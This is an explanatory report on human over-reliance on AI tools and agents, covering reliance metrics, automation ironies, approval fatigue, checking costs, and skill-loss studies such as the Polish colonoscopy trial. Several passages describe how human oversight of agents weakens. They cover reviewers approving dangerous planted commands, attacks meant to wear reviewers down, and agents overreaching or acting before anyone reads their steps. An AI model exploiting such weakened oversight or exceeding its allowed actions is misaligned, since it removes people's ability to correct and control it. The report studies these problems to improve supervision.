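# Over-reliance on AI tools: effects on human skill, human–AI communication and judgement in organisations

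## What is over-reliance on an autonomous tool?

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting one that is right. Engineers and psychologists developed both ideas before present-day AI, for autopilots, ships and factory control rooms. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of each. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so reduced the potential benefits of automation.

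The same errors now occur in offices, hospitals and software firms, where people hand whole tasks to AI systems and look at the result afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that deployment of such systems rose sharply during 2025, and that they also became more autonomous.

### Supervising an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly, but there is no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses independent work on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) directs its own process and use of tools. It also describes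 a study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what an agent could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

A chatbot's answer is a single piece of text, and the reader can check it before acting on it. If a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile a year of invoices, the agent may open several hundred files, write a program to compare them, rewrite the program when it fails, correct entries in the ledger and send a summary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such a run is far harder to oversee than one answer, where oversight means monitoring the system and being able to correct or stop it. The intermediate steps appear faster than a person can review them, and a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones. Some steps, such as deleting a file or making a payment, may cause harm before anyone has read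 about them. The bookkeeper also has to supervise the software while trying to get the invoices reconciled. Many agents pause to ask permission for particular actions, but users who approve a long series of these requests stop paying close attention to them, a decline known as approval fatigue.

Over-reliance on an agent includes failing to intervene, because a person can accept an agent's action just by not stopping it, whereas accepting a chatbot's answer means doing something with it. Over-reliance can also begin before the agent acts. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts it as over-reliance when a user delegates a decision they should not have delegated.

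### Over-reliance and justified trust

Over-reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, and one can easily occur without the other. A clerk who distrusts a tool but has forty files to clear by noon may accept everything it produces. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, therefore warns against using people's ratings of their own trust to measure their reliance.

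Two further terms describe ways over-reliance can arise. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement, as when the bookkeeper sees a receipt that contradicts the agent's figure but keeps the figure anyway. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually worked, as when the bookkeeper stops opening the receipts. Either can leave the same wrong entry in the ledger. Researchers long studied the two separately, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

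A person can reasonably accept a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets 60% of cases right and an AI system that gets 99.999% right. If that person is unsure, following the system is sensible. But on the rare occasion when the system errs, the decision counts as over-reliance under a definition based only on outcomes. The paper calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and adds a second objection. Two loan applications contain the same details and receive the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice then counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

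The paper's alternative is "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate whenever the system can be expected to outperform the person. This is a fair account of ordinary justified trust and does not require always deferring to the system. An experienced photographer, for example, leaves the camera's automatic exposure on but overrides it in snow, where it can err.

Experimenters mostly count outcomes because they can observe them. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats a single wrong acceptance as proof of a fault. It is much more informative to look at many cases and see whether a person accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates reliance, defined as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, from the person's difficulty in telling situations apart, which it treats as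 a different source of loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. Its user accepts 88 of the 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The user corrects the two wrong answers they rejected and replaces the two right answers they rejected with mistakes.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 88 (final answer right) | 2 (final answer wrong) | 90 |
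| Tool wrong | 8 (final answer wrong) | 2 (final answer right) | 10 |

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. Over-reliance is the share of the tool's wrong answers that the user accepts. If the user accepts 8 of the 10 wrong answers, over-reliance is 80%. Under-reliance is the share of the tool's right answers that the user rejects. If the user rejects 2 of the 90 right answers, under-reliance is about 2%. The user has then corrected two errors and introduced two, so final accuracy is 90%, the same as the tool's accuracy alone.

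The arithmetic generalises. Write *a* for the tool's accuracy, *o* for over-reliance and *u* for under-reliance, and keep the assumption that every rejected wrong answer becomes right and every rejected right answer becomes wrong. Then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*),

and the user improves on the tool only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *au*. With *a* = 0.9, right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so one percentage point of under-reliance costs as much as nine points of over-reliance. The assumption is also generous to the user, because noticing that an answer is wrong is not the same as knowing the right one. Had the user repaired only one of the two rejected errors, final accuracy would have been 89%, worse than no checking at all.

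How often the user accepts the tool's answers is a weak measure of over-reliance. Here the user accepts 96 of 100 answers. Accuracy would be 94% if the four rejected answers were all wrong and the user corrected them, but 86% if all four were right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a system is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

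An over-reliance rate of 80% also does not show that the user would be better off without the tool. Someone who would get 70 of the hundred cases right alone gets 20 more right by using it this way. A user who had no way to pick out the ten errors would do best to accept all hundred answers, and their over-reliance rate would then be 100%. Whether 80% is excessive depends on how much work checking would have taken and how much harm the eight accepted errors do.

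An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both rates are needed. The AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants saw its overall advice alone, with separate advice for each type of input, with explanations, or with both additions. The share of trials on which they followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. The experiment detected differences between the versions only on trials where the AI was right, so the rise doesn't show that participants got better at rejecting wrong advice. Even the best group scored below the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

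The table also leaves out what the user thought before seeing the tool's answer. Suppose that in five of the eight accepted errors the user had already made the same mistake. The tool did not mislead the user in those cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. On that measure, the user faced five wrong answers and switched to three of them, so over-reliance is 60%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also requires that the person's first answer was correct. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare unless one knows which cases the researchers counted.

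Under-reliance can be the larger error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams who answered questions with AI help. The AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, while they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help. The 1.7% is not comparable with the 80% above, because it is a share of the teams' correct first answers, not of the AI's errors.

### Performance with and without the tool

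The 90% in the example is assisted performance, the score of person and tool together. Unassisted performance is how well the person does without the tool, which the table does not show. The user might get 85 cases right alone in the first year and 70 in the third. If the user still accepts and corrects the tool's output in the same pattern, the joint score is 90% in both years, and an employer who measures only finished work will not notice the decline.

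Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. In failed skill formation, a beginner who has always worked with the tool never acquires the skill. To demonstrate deskilling, a researcher needs to measure the same people's unassisted performance before and after a period of AI use, ideally with a comparison group. Beginners have no earlier skill to measure, so to demonstrate failed skill formation, a researcher should compare them with similar beginners who learned without the tool.

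Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from "overdependence", a lasting habit of substituting the tool for one's own thinking. They note that each can occur without the other. Someone who hands every calculation to a tool that never errs is not over-relying on it, but may still forget how to calculate. Ibrahim and colleagues find slower mental arithmetic acceptable with calculators, because calculators are reliable and replace one narrow skill. They are more worried about language models, which are less reliable and which people use for writing, reasoning and judgement.

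### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation can weaken the people who supervise it. It is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

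Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. It is hard to teach in a classroom, since operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

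The operator also loses awareness of the current situation. Bainbridge observes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had this preparation and decides with minimal information. Monitoring does not solve the problem, because after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which very little happens. Requiring a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

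Operators usually have to take over manually when the process is behaving abnormally and needs unusual actions, so at that moment they ought to be more skilled and less burdened than average. The earlier steps have had the opposite effect. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She also saw that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

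Human-factors researchers now use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for what happens when people move from doing a task to supervising it. They lose track of the task's state, and are then slow to notice a failure and poorly prepared to take control. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is a position paper, and Bainbridge's is an argument from the human-factors research of her time, so neither measures how large the effect is for users of agents.

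The analogy with a control room is also imperfect, because much of Bainbridge's argument depends on time pressure. She acknowledges that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, and a programmer can often stop a coding agent and take the time to work out what it did. Stopping the agent helps less if it has already sent a payment, and extra time does not help a programmer who can no longer follow the code.

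### From reliance to decisions

Bainbridge's reasoning about the single operator can be extended to the organisation. People who rely heavily on AI practise less, so their skills weaken. As a result, they give the system poorer instructions and understand less of what it reports, which reduces the common ground between them, or shared knowledge of the task's goals and progress. Managers then make bad decisions for the organisation based on reports that nobody has properly understood.

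This chain is a hypothesis, and each link needs its own evidence. Tests of unassisted performance help test whether reliance affects skill, but they do not show whether less skilled people write worse instructions. To test that, researchers would have to compare the instructions themselves. The link to organisational decisions needs evidence from organisations, where a second reviewer or an independent source of data may catch what one person misses. Bengio and colleagues call the possible wider effects of declining skills, such as weaker human oversight and institutional accountability, "highly speculative" and note that methods to detect or measure them are lacking.

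A chain is also less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of three links had an independent 70% chance of holding, all three would hold only about a third of the time. But the bad outcome at the end can happen without the whole chain. For example, a board can approve a budget based on an agent's mistaken forecast even when the organisation's analysts are as capable as ever.

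## Why do people stop checking a tool that usually works?

People check a tool less as it proves reliable, partly because it is hard to stay attentive when nothing goes wrong. But checking also takes time and mostly finds nothing, so checking less may be a sensible choice. A reminder to pay attention will do little for someone who has correctly concluded that most checks are a waste of time.

### How attention slips

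People most often stop checking because they have other work to do. A bookkeeper's tax return makes no progress unless she works on it, while an AI agent keeps processing invoices whether or not she watches, so she gives her attention to the return. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they use and then surveyed 115. How closely these practitioners checked an agent's work depended on how much time they had, as well as on their trust in the agent and the possible consequences of its actions.

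People probably underreport how often they stop checking. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, closed survey questions were poor at revealing when students had handed their judgement over to AI. Almost all the students reported that AI helped their teams reach their goals or save time, while focus groups revealed that students had surrendered their judgement.

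Rare errors are also hard to watch for. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applies to watching a display on which very little happens, and reviewing an agent's work is not quite so passive. But a reviewer who checks 20 entries a day from a tool with a 1% error rate sees about one mistake in a working week. They come to expect correct entries and get little practice at recognising a wrong one.

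Another reason is anchoring, in which a suggestion seen first influences later judgement. A bookkeeper who reads "travel, 420" before opening the receipt will probably look for signs that the receipt fits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often when they saw it before forming their own. Advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have held back. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect may not be as large with a tool that is mostly right.

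Fluent text also misleads people, because readers often treat careful writing as a sign that the writer took care over the content. That is a fair guess about a human colleague, but a language model can produce equally polished text when the content is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, although a test provides evidence only about what it covers.

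### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in easily because the right answer is nearly always yes and the work stops until the user gives it. The request may also give the user little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents' access to files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of problems that the paper examined. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session, and 31 involved requests too uninformative to judge.

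Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure proves fatigue, because an attentive user would also have approved 97% of the requests if 97% of them were harmless.

A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve. For the 2026 announcement, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

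Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose by approving, so developers guarding their own production systems may well do better. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the approval requests with an automated check. Even so, if five in six people approve a dangerous command early in a session, the requests cannot provide much protection. Salerno and colleagues also describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

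The effects of fatigue can also become permanent. Software that learns from past approvals when to stop requesting them may record a tired user's clicks as that user's wishes, and Salerno and colleagues advise designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Attackers may also exploit the habit of approving requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down before the harmful request arrives.

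### When a check is worth its cost

None of this shows that people ought to check everything. Let *p* be the probability that the tool's output is wrong, *c* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss the error would cause and *k* the cost of checking. A check pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches half of all errors, and each uncaught error loses $500. At a 10% error rate, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $500 = $25, so checking is worthwhile. At a 1% error rate, it saves only $2.50, so a person who checks anyway loses an average of $2.50 each time. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2%.

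| Situation | Error rate | Chance of catching an error | Loss to the checker | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable tool | 10% | 50% | 500 | 25 | Yes |
| Reliable tool | 1% | 50% | 500 | 2.5 | No |
| Unreliable tool, others bear nine-tenths of the loss | 10% | 50% | 50 | 2.5 | No |
| Fairly reliable tool | 3% | 50% | 500 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Fairly reliable tool, less skilled checker | 3% | 30% | 500 | 4.5 | No |

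A better tool can therefore lead to more damage from errors, even if its user behaves sensibly. At a 3% error rate, the user checks, and the errors that slip through cause average damage of 7.5 per task. If the error rate falls to 1.9%, checking is no longer worthwhile, and the average damage rises to 9.5. The user is still better off because their total loss, including the burden of checking, falls from 12.5 to 9.5, but anyone else harmed by the errors is worse off.

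People who check a tool's output often bear only part of the loss from a wrong decision. For example, checking an unreliable tool might cost a clerk 5 and be worth 25 to everyone taken together. If the clerk would bear only a tenth of the loss, the check is worth 2.5 to the clerk, who has no selfish reason to do it. Even a clerk who is neither tired nor biased may therefore skip it. An employer could change this incentive by rewarding clerks for catching errors or by reducing the cost of the check.

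A decline in the checker's skill lowers *c*, the chance that a check catches an error. When that chance is 50%, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 2%. The threshold rises to 3.3% when the chance is 30%, and to 10% when it is 10%. If checking also maintains the skill, each skipped check makes the next one slightly less worthwhile, and a person can gradually stop checking through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. The formula misses this effect because it counts only the immediate loss. It also leaves out checks that replace a right answer with a wrong one, which make checking less worthwhile.

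Its most doubtful assumption is that the user knows *p*. Someone who never checks cannot tell whether an update has made the tool worse, or whether this month's invoices are of a kind it handles badly. An occasional check can be worth making just to learn how reliable the tool is, even when the chance of catching an error would not justify the effort.

### The recruiter experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, formally models a similar trade-off. A recruiter sees a machine's signal about a candidate and either follows it or takes a closer look, which always reveals the truth but reduces the recruiter's payoff by *C*. A correct decision is worth 1. The closer look is worthwhile only if the signal leaves the probability that the candidate is good between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, a recruiter who is 70% sure the candidate is good takes the closer look,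 and one who is 90% sure does not. A more precise machine makes recruiters sure more often, so they look less, and the joint accuracy of recruiter and machine can fall as the machine improves. It rises again once the machine is nearly perfect.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired from an online freelance platform to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision as right or wrong. He randomly assigned the recruiters to no AI or to an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and told them how accurate theirs was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, with feedback after each,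 and then 32 more without feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

The main analysis covers those last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, each figure for an AI group is the average for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI group's tool. The confidence-weighted score runs from 1 to 10 and is highest for correct decisions made with confidence.

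| AI provided | Recruiters' accuracy | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool were one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% tool, a gap that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Their advantage on the confidence-weighted score is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls. There is much stronger evidence that recruiters with the weaker tool spent longer on each application, by over 11 seconds, though they did not click on significantly more of the applicant's details. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary for managers, describes the results as "clear and striking", which is true of the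 time spent but not of the accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weaker tool spent 50% longer. So the experiment is better evidence that people look harder when they expect mistakes than that a good tool makes them look less than they would alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, raises two objections. The first is that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of those words might have produced the effect. The second objection, which is more damaging to the title's metaphor, is that recruiters lost accuracy on this task by relying on the tools too little. The 85% tool would have scored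 85% on its own, but the recruiters using it scored 74%. Even those with the nearly perfect tool overruled it often enough to score only about 85%.

The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and argues that the tension remains without it. People probably do put in less effort when a tool seems better, as the checking formula predicts. Whether that harms the final decision depends on how much the person could have added, which here was very little.

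### Cognitive surrender

Recruiters in that experiment knew how often their tool was wrong, but the people Shaw and Nave (2026) studied in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* did not. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a long multiplication, but keeps thinking about the problem.

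The three experiments used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. It gave a short, confident explanation with each answer.

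Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with access were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

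The 79.8% over-reliance rate overstates the chatbot's effect, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm. If the whole drop is attributed to the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot, accuracy on those puzzles fell by roughly 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

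Later experiments tested the effects of time pressure, payment and feedback. A 30-second limit per puzzle made people less accurate overall but not noticeably more likely to accept wrong advice, which they followed 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Haste alone therefore seems a poor explanation. Payment and feedback together made more difference. When participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right, they rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, it is unclear which helped.

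These results fit the checking formula quite well. In the first experiment, participants lost nothing by making a mistake and nobody told them how often the chatbot was wrong, so they had little reason to check. Payment gave people more to lose, and feedback corrected their estimate of the error rate. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, which suggests that the formula is only part of the explanation.

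"Surrender" may be too strong a word for what the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people adopted an answer, but not what they thought about first. Someone who reads a plausible explanation and finds no fault in it has applied some scrutiny. People who know from experience that chatbots usually solve such puzzles also have a decent reason to adopt the answer, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, so it is an odd model for a tool that usually works. But if people accept four in five wrong answers from a tool that fails this often, there is no obvious reason to expect them to catch a larger share of the errors of a tool that rarely fails.

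### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people use Claude Code for their own work. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

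Anthropic reads the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change of method, although the rise in automatic approval alone looks like complacency. A new user sees every action in advance and can refuse it, so seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic describes as "some form of active monitoring". The company's August figures lend this some support, since users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Checking plans makes sense because one objection can prevent many bad steps. Salerno and colleagues also found practitioners setting limits beforehand and reviewing results afterwards, as well as watching the agent work.

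The interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. If a user stops refusing actions and starts interrupting them instead, interruptions increase, but supervision may stay the same or fall. Most interruptions also aren't attempts to catch an error. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

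Anthropic mentions further explanations in a footnote: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each action. Software is also unusually easy to test, so the pattern may not carry over to work that takes as much expertise to check as to do. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day and may have differed from casual users from the start.

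Among customers in the study who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people focus their supervision where it is most useful. Complex tasks presumably go wrong more often, so checking them should be more valuable. But each check also takes longer and is less likely to find the fault, and when there are many steps to approve, the effort may outweigh the benefit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes a hypothesis for future testing that people who watch an agent and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely. This would be harmless if they noticed the problems they missed in the requests while watching the agent.

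An agent can take over some of the checking by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval. A user whose agent reliably asks when uncertain can reasonably watch it less. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent that goes wrong without any sign of uncertainty will not stop to ask.

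These records show how often people step in, but not how many of the agent's mistakes they catch. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be stopping nearly every serious error or hardly any. Most likely, experienced users shift their attention to plans and finished work, where checking achieves more, and almost stop reading individual requests. Whether that is good supervision depends on how much damage a single unread action can do before the user sees the result.

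## Do experienced professionals lose skills when they use AI?

Experienced professionals may lose skills when they use AI, but the evidence is limited. In one Polish study, experienced doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after a few months of using it than they had before, but their patients and workload also changed over those months. Later studies in Japan and Norway found no decline. The clearest account of professionals forgetting how to do their work comes from an accounting firm that used non-AI software.

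### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection systems mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

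Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The doctors had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

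| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth. The standard error of the fall is

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) ≈ 0.023,

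or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, which matches the published interval.

This calculation treats the 1,443 examinations as independent, although only 19 doctors performed them. If some doctors' rates fell a lot and others' hardly changed, the examinations contain less information than the same number of independent ones would. If this doubled the variance, the interval would run from a rise of 0.3 points to a fall of 12.4, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

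Budzyń and colleagues partly dealt with the problem by using a regression that gives each doctor a separate underlying detection rate and adjusts for patients' age and sex. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the introduction of AI (odds ratio 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89). But they still assumed that the change was the same for every doctor, and the breakdown by doctors' sex suggests that it was not. The 14 men's detection rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance, while the five women's fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The women performed about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so it seems more likely that a few individuals' rates fell steeply, for whatever reason.

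Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. At one, the rate dropped 12.1 points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain the larger falls at those centres, but it is a poorer explanation of why the rate fell at all four, because the centres were not chosen for having high rates that autumn.

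### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed in the winter of 2021–22 could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, would have helped to test the second possibility, but the researchers had no data on it.

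Patients in the second period included more men (45.4% against 38.0%), which should have raised detection, and were slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, which no statistical adjustment can make up for. In the critique *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, concludes that some confounding probably remains and that it is unclear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period had been randomly allocated to that group.

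The examinations with AI partly test whether the doctors lost skill. A change in patients or workload should reduce detection with and without AI, whereas a loss of skill should have less effect when AI is pointing out adenomas. Detection with AI was 25.3%, about three points below the same doctors' rate before AI was introduced. Either AI could not make up for the lost skill, or part of the fall had another cause. In the second period, the rate with AI was 3.0 points higher than the rate without it, but the rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.5 to 7.5, which is too wide to tell which explanation is right.

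Budzyń and colleagues use the same figures to draw a bolder inference about earlier randomised trials, in which doctors found more adenomas with AI than without it. They suggest that prior exposure to AI may have weakened the doctors' unassisted performance and so exaggerated the benefit of AI. Zhou points out that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

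Another objection, raised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's other outcomes, since neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first point is weak. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which is also a fall of about a fifth, and missed statistical significance (p = 0.07) because the count varies a lot between patients. The second is stronger, since advanced adenomas stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. However, they are rare, and a less attentive doctor would presumably miss small growths first.

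Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably had not lost a skill through disuse. They performed at least 648 examinations without AI in the second period, so they had nearly as much unassisted practice as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was in use. Doctors used to waiting for the system's marks may keep waiting when they work without AI. This habit could form within weeks and might disappear just as quickly.

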